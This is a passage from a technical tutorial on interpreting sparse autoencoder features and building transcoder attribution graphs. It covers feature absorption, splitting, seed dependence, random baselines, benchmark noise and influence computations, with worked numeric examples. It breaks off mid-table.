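Once a dictionary is loaded, a researcher can list the features active on a prompt within seconds, but working out which of them matter and what they mean takes much longer. Spelling is a good example because anyone can check the answer. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that state the first letters of a few example words, such as "tartan" and "mirth", and end where the first letter of "dog" should come. The model should continue with "D". If the residual stream at "dog" encodes that the word starts with D, an SAE there should have a feature for it.

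### The procedure

1. Run the prompt, record the activations at the SAE's layer, and pick a number that measures the output of interest. Chanin and colleagues use the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25.
2. Leave out the first token. In many models its activation vector is enormous whatever the text, so the features active there reveal little about the prompt but can swamp a ranking.
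3. List the features active on the remaining tokens. A 20-token prompt and an L0 of 50 give about 950 activations to sort through.
4. Rank them by their estimated effect on the output.
5. For the features near the top, read passages that activate each one strongly, moderately and weakly.
6. Write a label definite enough that new text could prove it wrong.
7. Test the label on text that played no part in writing it.
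8. Ablate or steer the feature and see whether the output changes as the label predicts.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well, so step 8 is necessary.

### Ranking features by effect

Let $m$ be the output measure, $\mathbf{x}$ the residual stream at one token, $a_i$ the activation of feature $i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ its decoder direction. Ablating the feature subtracts $a_i\mathbf{d}_i$ from $\mathbf{x}$. The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} m$ lists how fast $m$ rises with each entry of $\mathbf{x}$, so the feature's contribution to the output is roughly

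$$\text{effect}_i \approx a_i \left(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} m\right)$$

One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every feature at once.

Sorting features by activation ignores the dot product, so it can put them in the wrong order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that feature A has an activation of 20 and a dot product of 0.01, so it raises the logit by 0.2. Feature B has an activation of 6 and a dot product of 0.2, so it raises the logit by 1.2. Sorting by activation puts A first, although B multiplies the odds of the answer by about 3.3 and A by only 1.2. A might represent something prominent but irrelevant, such as the language of the text.

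The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the feature's activation. Later layers are not linear, so the estimate can be far off for a feature with a large activation. It is best used to make a shortlist of features to ablate, since ablating the top twenty one at a time takes only twenty more runs. Chanin and colleagues use integrated gradients, a more careful version that averages the gradient over several points between zero and the feature's actual activation.

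Replacing the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction would change the output even without ablating a feature, so Chanin and colleagues add the reconstruction error back. The ablated run then differs from the original by only one feature. Past layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, ablating features at "dog" has little effect on the answer, because attention has already moved information about the starting letter to the final token. A null result in a late layer may only mean that the model has already copied the information to another token.

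### Writing labels and scoring them

The passages that activate a feature most strongly are the easiest to label but often the least representative. Chanin and colleagues note that most researchers studying SAE features look mainly at these passages, which can mislead them. A feature whose top ten examples all come from court rulings may also fire weakly on formal writing of any kind, and weak activations usually far outnumber strong ones.

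Labeling 16,000 features by hand is impractical, so researchers usually have a language model do it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) use a typical set-up in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They draw 200 random features from an SAE, leaving out those that almost never fire. For each feature, GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 of the passages that activate it most strongly and writes a short description. A second copy gets only the description and 100 new passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. Half of them do, at varying strengths. The feature's score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing scores about 0.5.

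This kind of test is called detection. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two others. In fuzzing, the examples have certain tokens marked, and the language model judges whether those tokens activate the feature. In simulation, the model predicts how strongly each token activates the feature, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activations. Simulation is the oldest of the three and takes the most compute.

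Scores from different set-ups aren't comparable. Korznikov and colleagues report an average of 0.90 for an SAE on Gemma 2 2B. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports 0.72 for one on Pythia 160M. The models, SAEs and testing procedures all differ, so the gap doesn't show which SAE is easier to interpret.

### Labels that fail on wider text

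Even a good score can belong to a label that hardly ever predicts the feature in ordinary text, because half of the test passages activate the feature and real text is nothing like that. Suppose that a feature fires in 100 passages out of 100,000, and that its label is right 90% of the time on both kinds of passage, for a score of 0.90. The label then fits 90 of the 100 passages that activate the feature. It also fits 9,990 of the 99,900 that don't. Of all the passages that match the label, fewer than 1% activate the feature. (These numbers are invented, but most features are rare.)

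Precision and recall are worth measuring separately. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit the label, and recall is the share of cases covered by the label in which the feature fires. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, so it is high only if both are high.

Chanin and colleagues measured precision and recall for first letters, where the right answer is always known. In every Gemma Scope residual-stream SAE with 16k or 65k features, they took the feature for each letter that best matched a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have features with high precision and low recall, while those with a high L0 tended to have the reverse. F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. This roughly matches Google DeepMind's advice to use an L0 of 30 to 60, although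 Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these ranges as optimal because results vary so much between letters.

Researchers can detect low precision by reading a feature's weak activations and finding text unrelated to the label. Low recall is harder to notice, because passages that don't activate the feature don't appear among its activations. To check for it, researchers can write or search for passages that fit the label, in other languages, registers and formats, and run them through the model.

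### Feature splitting

A concept that has one feature in a small dictionary may have several in a larger one. For example, a "math" feature might split into "algebra", "geometry" and so on. The larger dictionary has room for these narrower features, and if only one of them fires at a time, the representation is as sparse as it was with the broad feature.

The Gemma Scope SAE for layer 0 with 16k features and an L0 of 105 has two features for tokens that start with the letter L. Feature 7112 fires when the letter is lowercase, and feature 7657 fires when it is a capital. Chanin and colleagues detect such splits by training a classifier on the most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a feature raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split. The second feature clearly raised F1 for L but barely changed it for N. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs.

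Splitting does little harm if the analyst knows about it, and for some purposes two L features are more useful than one. But someone who finds only feature 7112, ablates it, and sees that the model still spells "Lion" correctly might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use first-letter features. Analysts can avoid this mistake by looking for other L features, for instance by comparing decoder directions, and ablating them together.

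### Feature absorption

Absorption is related to splitting but is a worse problem. A broad feature still activates on most of its cases but fails to activate on a few. Narrower features activate on those instead, and their labels don't show this.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{h}$ its direction for the word "short", perpendicular and each of length 1. At the word "short" the activation is $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{h}$. An SAE with one feature for each direction reconstructs this perfectly with two activations of 1, so L0 and the L1 penalty are both 2. A single feature along $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{h}$, scaled to length 1, also reconstructs it perfectly, but with one activation of √2, so L0 is 1 and the L1 penalty is about 1.41. Training therefore favours the single feature. The penalty is lower only if the "starts with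 S" feature doesn't activate at "short", so the encoder learns not to activate it there.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy SAE with four features. The data contained four perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. When the directions appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one appeared only together with another, the broad feature stopped firing where both were present, and the narrow feature's decoder became the sum of the two directions. The other two features were unaffected.

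The same thing happens in Gemma 2 2B. In the layer 3 SAE with 16k features and an L0 of 59, feature 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", but feature 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, does. Feature 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating feature 1085 damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than ablating any other feature. The effect disappeared when the ablation left out the part of feature 1085 that lies along the probe's direction, which shows that the damage came from removing the spelling information in a feature labelled "short".

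To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues take tokens that the probe classifies correctly when none of the first-letter features fire. They count an absorption if one other feature has by far the largest effect on the spelling and points at least slightly in the probe's direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, with more in wider and sparser ones. The count is probably too low, because it misses cases where several features share the absorbed information or where the main first-letter feature still fires weakly.

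To an analyst, absorption looks like an unexplained gap in when a feature fires. For example, a feature for deceptive statements could fire on nearly every example in a test set but miss lies about invoices, because a narrower invoice feature has absorbed them. The examples that activate the deception feature would not show this gap.

The best-known reply is Matryoshka training, as in Gemma Scope 2. Because the first part of the dictionary has to work alone, a broad feature there can't leave gaps for later, narrower ones to fill. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, tried to reduce absorption further. They replaced a random 30% of the tokens in the training text with "...", so that concepts that normally appear together would do so less reliably. These are the absorption scores of their Matryoshka SAEs,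 where a higher number means less absorption:

| L0 | Pythia 160M, plain | Pythia 160M, masked | Gemma 2 2B, plain | Gemma 2 2B, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| 40 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| 80 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| 160 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

Masking helps at a low L0, but at a high L0 on Gemma it is slightly worse than no masking. The choice of L0 matters more than masking. These SAEs have only 4,096 features, and absorption gets worse with width, so a 256k dictionary may do worse even with Matryoshka training. These results also complicate the advice to draw graphs with an L0 of 10. If transcoders behave like SAEs here, a very sparse graph will be easy to read partly because its features have absorbed one another.

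### Different seeds, different features

An SAE's weights start as random numbers. If its features already existed in the model, those starting numbers shouldn't much affect which features it finds.

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random seed. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, choosing the pairing that made the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features were shared, and for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The share of features without a counterpart fell slowly as more SAEs were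 trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The loss function has many local minima, and training settles into one near its starting point. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller ReLU dictionaries had found over 90% agreement. The 30% figure therefore depends on the setup, but it comes from the kind of large dictionary that people now use.

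Features without a counterpart in the second SAE had lower labelling scores on average, but some were still easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a labelling score of 0.865, though its closest match in the second SAE was unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide the activation space, but not a list of the features the model actually uses.

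Not finding a feature for a concept is therefore very weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, since another seed might have produced one. A feature that appears under several seeds is more likely to reflect something in the model. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that it initialised every SAE in Gemma Scope with the same seed, so users can't easily compare seeds with the published SAEs. The shared seed may also explain some of the similarity between features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

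### Readable features from random models

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters after replacing the models' weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One version kept the trained token embeddings, and another used Pythia's published weights from before training. As a control, they fed a trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that even two occurrences of the same word got unrelated vectors. They then had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE and do the fuzzing test.

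On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. On the smaller Pythia-70M, the random versions scored noticeably lower, and Bricken and colleagues could also tell a trained one-layer model from a random one. But for models of a few billion parameters, a high average labelling score doesn't show that the features come from anything the model learned.

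The likely reason is that text is already sparse before a model processes it, since any given word is absent from most positions. If the input to a layer is a sparse mixture $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is mostly zeros, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z}$. This changes the directions but not $\mathbf{z}$, so an SAE can still recover it. A feature for the word "however" in such an SAE gets an excellent score but only identifies the input word.

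Heap and colleagues also tried a measure that does separate the models. Take the passages that activate a feature most and let $p_t$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

Entropy is 0 for a feature that fires on a single token and ln 8 ≈ 2.1 for one spread evenly over eight. It rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed lower in random models and didn't rise in the same way. High entropy doesn't show that a feature is meaningful, since the control had the highest entropy of all. But a value near 0 is a reason to check whether a label such as "contrast between two claims" predicts anything that "the word 'however'" doesn't. Heap and colleagues criticize the scores, but they say SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones.

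### Trained SAEs against random ones

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and randomised the SAE. They trained SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, with 500 million tokens each, next to three handicapped versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust each direction, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point.
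- The frozen encoder keeps its random patterns, so training affects only the thresholds and the decoder.

If the usual scores measure whether an SAE has learned the model's features, these versions should do much worse. The results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with BatchTopK (a form of TopK that applies the limit to a batch of tokens rather than each one) and an L0 of 160, were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
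|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the SAE reconstructs. Probing measures how well one or five features can classify a text by properties such as topic, language or sentiment, where random guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing transfers some feature values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak. On automated labels, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

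The abstract's claim that random baselines "match" trained SAEs is somewhat too strong. Its probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and its editing figure from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline did well on every measure. Across all layers and models, trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

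The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction learned in training that is perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test with a limit of 0.95, which still allows a cosine of about 0.31. Probing fell only to 0.64 and editing to 0.68, so the room for learning doesn't fully explain the results.

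A label describes when a feature fires, which depends on the encoder. Both decoder baselines have encoders that learn freely, so it isn't very surprising that their features are readable. The frozen-encoder baseline does fix when features fire, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. That is still high enough to be a problem for anyone who picks a few attractive features out of a dictionary and presents them as evidence. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will fit almost any concept by luck, and even the frozen encoder had features with plausible labels such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

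These experiments cover only SAEs, and Korznikov and colleagues don't claim that transcoders would show the same gaps. The results also give no reason to assume that transcoders would do better.

### What SAEBench measures

Most of these scores come from SAEBench, the standard suite of tests for comparing SAEs. It includes probing, automated labels, RAVEL (the causal editing test) and two tests that ablate features. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on deliberately biased data, for example with only male doctors, then ablates the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates the features tied to one class, such as one profession, and measures whether the classifier for that class loses more accuracy than the classifiers for other classes. SAEBench also tests for absorption and a few other specific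 problems.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the tests. He first ran each one five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds, so any variation was noise. From this he worked out how far apart two SAEs must score, in one run each, before the difference means anything:

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with 113 datasets (sae-probes), one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
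| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features ablated | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features ablated | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features ablated | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Chanin then tracked SAEs through training. Scores should rise as an SAE learns, but SCR and TPP with 500 features ablated fell. Most of the other tests could distinguish very different SAEs but not similar ones. In a comparison of four Matryoshka variants with three seeds each, only 7 of 34 scores showed differences between variants that were clear of the noise, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. On several tests, the best variant was different for each seed. Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the remaining tests.

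The masked SAEs of Narayanaswamy and colleagues gained about 2 points out of 100 on TPP for Pythia at an L0 of 20, which is not evidence of an improvement if the noise there is similar to the noise on Gemma Scope. The audit did not cover the absorption test, so their main result is unaffected. In the comparison with random baselines, the gap between 0.72 and 0.69 on one-feature probing is smaller than the 0.035 that a single run can detect, so it does not establish whether the trained SAE is better. With five features, the noise is smaller and the trained SAE led by 0.05.

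### Tests where the true features are known

Researchers can check whether an SAE found the right features on synthetic data, but not on a real model, because nobody knows the real model's true features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and L0. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance. However, three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200.

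An SAE can evidently reconstruct well while getting nearly everything wrong. It is less clear how often this happens in practice, because the toy data have unusually many active directions for their size. They have 20 in 100 dimensions, or 20%, while an L0 of 160 in Gemma 2 2B is 7% of the model's dimensions. TopK's advantage also didn't carry over to Gemma, where its random baselines came about as close as those of the other types.

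SynthSAEBench is a more realistic version. It has 16,384 true features, of which 10,880 form 128 family trees. A feature in a tree can fire only if its parent does, and siblings never fire together, a kind of structure that leads to absorption. Some features are far more common than others. SAEs with 4,096 features train on the resulting activations, and two scores compare their features with the true ones. The first is the average cosine similarity between the SAE's decoder directions and the true directions matched to them. The second is an F1 score for whether each SAE feature fires when its best-matching true feature is present.

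Chanin used it to check which ordinary tests track real quality. He trained 35 SAEs of five types and added a perfect one, built directly from the true features. Probing with one feature did fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.70 with the direction score. But probing is less informative when accuracy is near its maximum. With 16 features in the probe, nearly every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, while their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP with 10 features ablated had a correlation of about zero with the direction score. SCR with 500 features ablated had a correlation of −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Even with 10 features ablated, SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the trained ones.

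Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAE types on SynthSAEBench. Matryoshka was the worst at recovering true directions, despite its reputation for reducing absorption, with an average best match of 0.31 to 0.38, compared with 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK. However, they reused the settings from their toy experiment, and Matryoshka might do better with settings chosen for this benchmark. Automated labels can't be tested this way because invented directions have no meaning to describe, so the score for these labels is the least validated, even though people cite it most often.

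### Checks before citing a feature

A benchmark can rank dictionaries at best. For a particular feature in a particular argument, it makes sense to check the following:

1. **Effect.** Ablating the feature, with the reconstruction error kept in, changes the output by more than ablating a few other features with similar activations at the same token.
2. **Range.** The label fits the moderate and weak activations as well as the strongest ones.
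3. **Precision and recall.** The label holds on new text in natural proportions, including near misses and passages that fit the label but come from a different kind of source.
4. **Simpler label.** The label predicts the feature better than a list of the words it fires on.
5. **Gaps.** Where the feature is silent but should fire, no other feature has a large effect. If one does, the claim should cover both features.
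6. **Siblings.** Features with similar directions or labels go into the same ablation.
7. **Second dictionary.** A similar feature appears in an SAE trained from another seed, or at least in one of another width.
8. **Luck.** If the feature was the best match out of thousands, its score comes from data that played no part in choosing it, and the same search through an SAE with a frozen encoder finds nothing as good.

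## Building an attribution graph for one prompt

A feature that passes these checks is only one step in a computation. Other features activate it, and much of its effect on the output may run through features in later layers. An attribution graph shows these connections for one prompt and one predicted token.

### Circuits made from SAE features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built graphs of this kind in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, using SAEs they trained on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M. They kept the SAEs' reconstruction errors as nodes alongside the features, so rewriting the computation this way didn't change the model's output.

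Marks and colleagues used subject-verb agreement as their main test case. They took pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured $m$, the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's importance is the change in $m$ when that node takes the value it has on the other prompt. They estimated this change with the gradient method that ranks SAE features by effect, using the node's value on the other prompt instead of zero. They kept the nodes whose estimated effect passed a threshold, estimated the edges in a similar way, and averaged over many pairs.

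The resulting circuits needed fewer than 100 nodes to preserve most of the model's performance when everything outside the circuit was held at its average value. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to preserve half. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is somewhat unfair, because some of the nodes in the smaller circuits are error terms, and each error term is a whole vector that can carry far more information than a neuron. Removing the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

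For tracing, the bigger problem is that the edges are only approximate, because they run through the MLP's nonlinear neurons. Take a single neuron that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and suppose that feature A adds 3 to the input. The effect of A then depends on what everything else adds (the numbers are invented):

| Input from everything else | Output with A | Output without A | True effect of A | Gradient estimate |
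|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient is the slope at the current point, so it overestimates A's effect when removing A would take the neuron past its bend. Marks and colleagues therefore mostly used integrated gradients, which average the slope at ten points between the two values. For the −2 row this gives 0.9, close to the true effect of 1, but it takes more computation.

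A transcoder takes the neurons out of the path. Hanna and colleagues chose transcoders for their library because the edges are more accurate.

### The local replacement model

Swapping every MLP for its transcoder is not enough. Each transcoder makes errors, later layers read those errors and add their own, and the final prediction may change. Ameisen and colleagues correct for this by building a local replacement model, which works for one prompt only:

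1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record every MLP's output, every head's attention pattern, and every normalisation factor.
2. Replace each MLP with its transcoder.
3. At each layer and token, add the recorded MLP output minus the transcoder's output. This fixed vector is the error node.
4. Use the recorded attention patterns instead of computing new ones.
5. Use the recorded normalisation factors too.

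The simplified transformer equations left out normalisation. The model divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its size before attention or an MLP reads it. That size depends on everything in the vector, so a feature that writes more strongly also shrinks the contributions of all the others. Treating the divisor as a constant removes this interaction.

With these corrections, every activation and logit matches the original model exactly by construction, so the match doesn't measure the quality of the transcoders. Even a transcoder that always outputs zero would match exactly, because the error nodes would contain the whole MLP output. The error nodes are constants from one run, so the match doesn't carry over to other prompts.

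What the corrections achieve is to make the connections between features linear. A head with a fixed attention pattern copies a fixed mixture of information, dividing by a constant is linear, and error nodes are constants. The only nonlinear functions left are the ones that decide whether a feature is active. Before that function applies, the input to feature $t$ is a plain sum over everything upstream:

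$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

The sum runs over tokens, error nodes and active features from earlier layers, at the same or earlier token positions. Transcoders with biases add a constant. ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU leave an active feature's value unchanged, so this sum is also its activation. An activation of 3.0 might consist of 1.5 from one feature, 0.9 from a token and 0.6 from an error node.

The transcoder method's edges are therefore exact, but only for the local replacement model, in which attention cannot shift. This restriction matters a great deal on some prompts. The gradients that Marks and colleagues used for node effects are approximate, but they estimate effects in the original model, including those that come from shifts in attention.

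### The weight of an edge

An edge is the source feature's activation times a weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \mathbf{e}_t^{\top} P\, \mathbf{d}_s$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_s$ is the direction that the source feature writes, and $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the pattern that the target feature looks for. The matrix $P$ sums over all the routes by which information can get from one to the other without passing through another feature. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector as it is, or goes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the attention weight and by a matrix that determines what the head copies. (The fixed normalisation factors are part of $P$ as well.)

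Suppose a feature at "Dallas" has an activation of 5, and two heads connect it to a target feature at the last word of the prompt. The first head puts an attention weight of 0.6 on "Dallas", and what it copies has a dot product of 0.3 with the target's pattern. The second has an attention weight of 0.1 and a dot product of −0.2. The path weight is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the edge is 5 × 0.16 = 0.8.

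A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes a different direction at each layer, so its edge adds up the contributions from every layer between source and target:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} \mathbf{e}_t^{\top} P_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, \mathbf{d}_s^{(\ell)}$$

Tokens and error nodes have no activation to multiply by. Their edges use the token's embedding or the error vector in place of $a_s\mathbf{d}_s$.

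If the route stays in the residual stream at one token, the weight is the dot product of $\mathbf{e}_t$ and $\mathbf{d}_s$ (or the sum of these products over layers for a CLT), apart from normalisation, and is the same for every prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues use this to work out what a feature responds to without running any text, by taking the dot product of the feature's pattern with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so it probably responds to Polish surnames.

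It would be convenient to draw one wiring diagram for all prompts from these fixed weights, but it doesn't work well. All the features share the residual stream, so two features that never fire together can still have a large dot product. Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature that makes their 18-layer model name a game, and many of its strongest fixed connections had no clear link to games. They got more sensible connections by multiplying each fixed weight $V_{ij}$, from feature $i$ to feature $j$, by a measure of how often the two are active together:

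$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) handles inhibition badly because a feature that reliably suppresses another is never active at the same time as it. It also covers only routes through the residual stream, not those through attention. A graph for one prompt avoids most of the interference because it includes only features active on that prompt.

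### One backward pass per target

Computing each edge separately would be slow, because 2,600 active features form over three million pairs, each with many routes through the heads. But all the edges into one target share the vector $P^{\top}\mathbf{e}_t$, and a backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives this vector for every earlier layer and token at once.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes how this works in practice. The software places the target's pattern $\mathbf{e}_t$ as a gradient at the point where the target reads the residual stream, then runs a backward pass through the local replacement model. It blocks gradients at the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the transcoder features. Blocking them at the features makes the edges direct, because influence that passes through an intermediate feature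 belongs to that feature's own edges. For every upstream node, the software then takes the dot product of the gradient at that node's location with the vector the node writes.

One backward pass therefore gives all the incoming edges of one target, so 2,600 features take 2,600 passes. The library by Hanna and colleagues handles 256 targets at a time by default, so it needs 11 batches.

For an output token, the pattern is the vector that converts the residual stream into that token's logit, minus the average of these vectors over the whole vocabulary. Subtracting the average removes the part that shifts all logits equally, which doesn't change any probabilities.

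### Choosing the outputs to explain

By default, Hanna and colleagues trace back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from the smallest number that covers 0.95 of the probability, whichever is fewer. For the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma 2 2B gives "Austin" a probability of 0.441, and the next four tokens have probabilities from 0.077 down to 0.036. The five after that can have at most 0.036 each, so ten tokens cover at most about 0.83, and the limit of ten applies. A confident prediction might need only one or two tokens.

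The graph explains only the next token, so the prompt has to stop right before the word of interest. Hanna and Ameisen wanted to know how Qwen3 models choose between "is" and "are" when counting animals. They wrote the beginning of the model's reply themselves, up to "Now, there", and traced the next word.

To show why a model preferred one token to another, the library can also trace the difference between their logits. A feature that raises both logits equally has no direct edge to this difference, so the graph concentrates on what affects them differently. This could help with another task, in which Qwen3 had to choose "an" over "a" because the next word would be "accountant". Features for "accountant" carried only a small part of the influence, and Hanna and Ameisen think that much of the rest ran through features that promote articles in general, raising both "a" and "an".

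### From edges to influence

The software collects the edges in an adjacency matrix, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Ranking the nodes requires measuring each node's influence along every path to the output, because an early feature may have no direct edge to the output and still account for most of it through other nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues compute this in three steps. They replace every edge with its absolute value, divide each row by its total so that a node's inputs add up to 1, and call the strength of a path the product of its edges. If $N$ is the normalised matrix, $N^2$ contains the total strength of all two-step paths, $N^3$ that of all three-step paths, and so on. Their sum has a simple formula:

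$$F = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

The series is finite because edges only run forward through the model. A node's influence is its entry in the output token's row of $F$. If there are several output tokens, its influence is the average of its entries in their rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

Here is an invented graph with one token, two features, one error node and one logit:

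| Target | Total input | From the token | From A | From B | From the error node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 2.0 | 2.0 | – | – | – |
| Feature B | 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | – | 0.6 |
| Logit | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the shares:

| Target | From the token | From A | From B | From the error node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1.00 | – | – | – |
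| Feature B | 0.30 | 0.50 | – | 0.20 |
| Logit | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

Four paths lead from the token to the logit:

- token → logit: 0.10
- token → A → logit: 1.00 × 0.15 = 0.15
- token → B → logit: 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18
- token → A → B → logit: 1.00 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30

The token's influence is therefore 0.73. The error node has a direct path of 0.15 and a path through B of 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, for a total of 0.27. Feature B's influence is 0.60, and feature A's is 0.15 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.45. The matrix formula gives the same numbers and avoids listing every path, which would be impractical in a graph with thousands of nodes.

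The token is the most important of the four when all paths are counted, even though its share from direct edges alone is the smallest, at 0.10. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that influence through all paths predicted the effect of ablating a feature better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the logit did.

### The replacement score and the completeness score

Tokens and error nodes are the only nodes with no inputs, so all influence on the output starts at one or the other. The replacement score is the share that starts at tokens, which is 0.73 in the invented graph. The other 0.27 starts at error nodes, which represent the parts of the MLPs' output that the transcoders failed to reconstruct. The graph does not show what produced those parts.

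The completeness score looks at each node's inputs separately. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the share of node $t$'s input that comes directly from error nodes, and $I_t$ its influence on the output. The logit itself counts with its probability, or 1 if there is only one logit. Then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - \varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

where $t$ runs over the nodes that have inputs. For the invented graph:

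| Node | Influence | Share of input not from errors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
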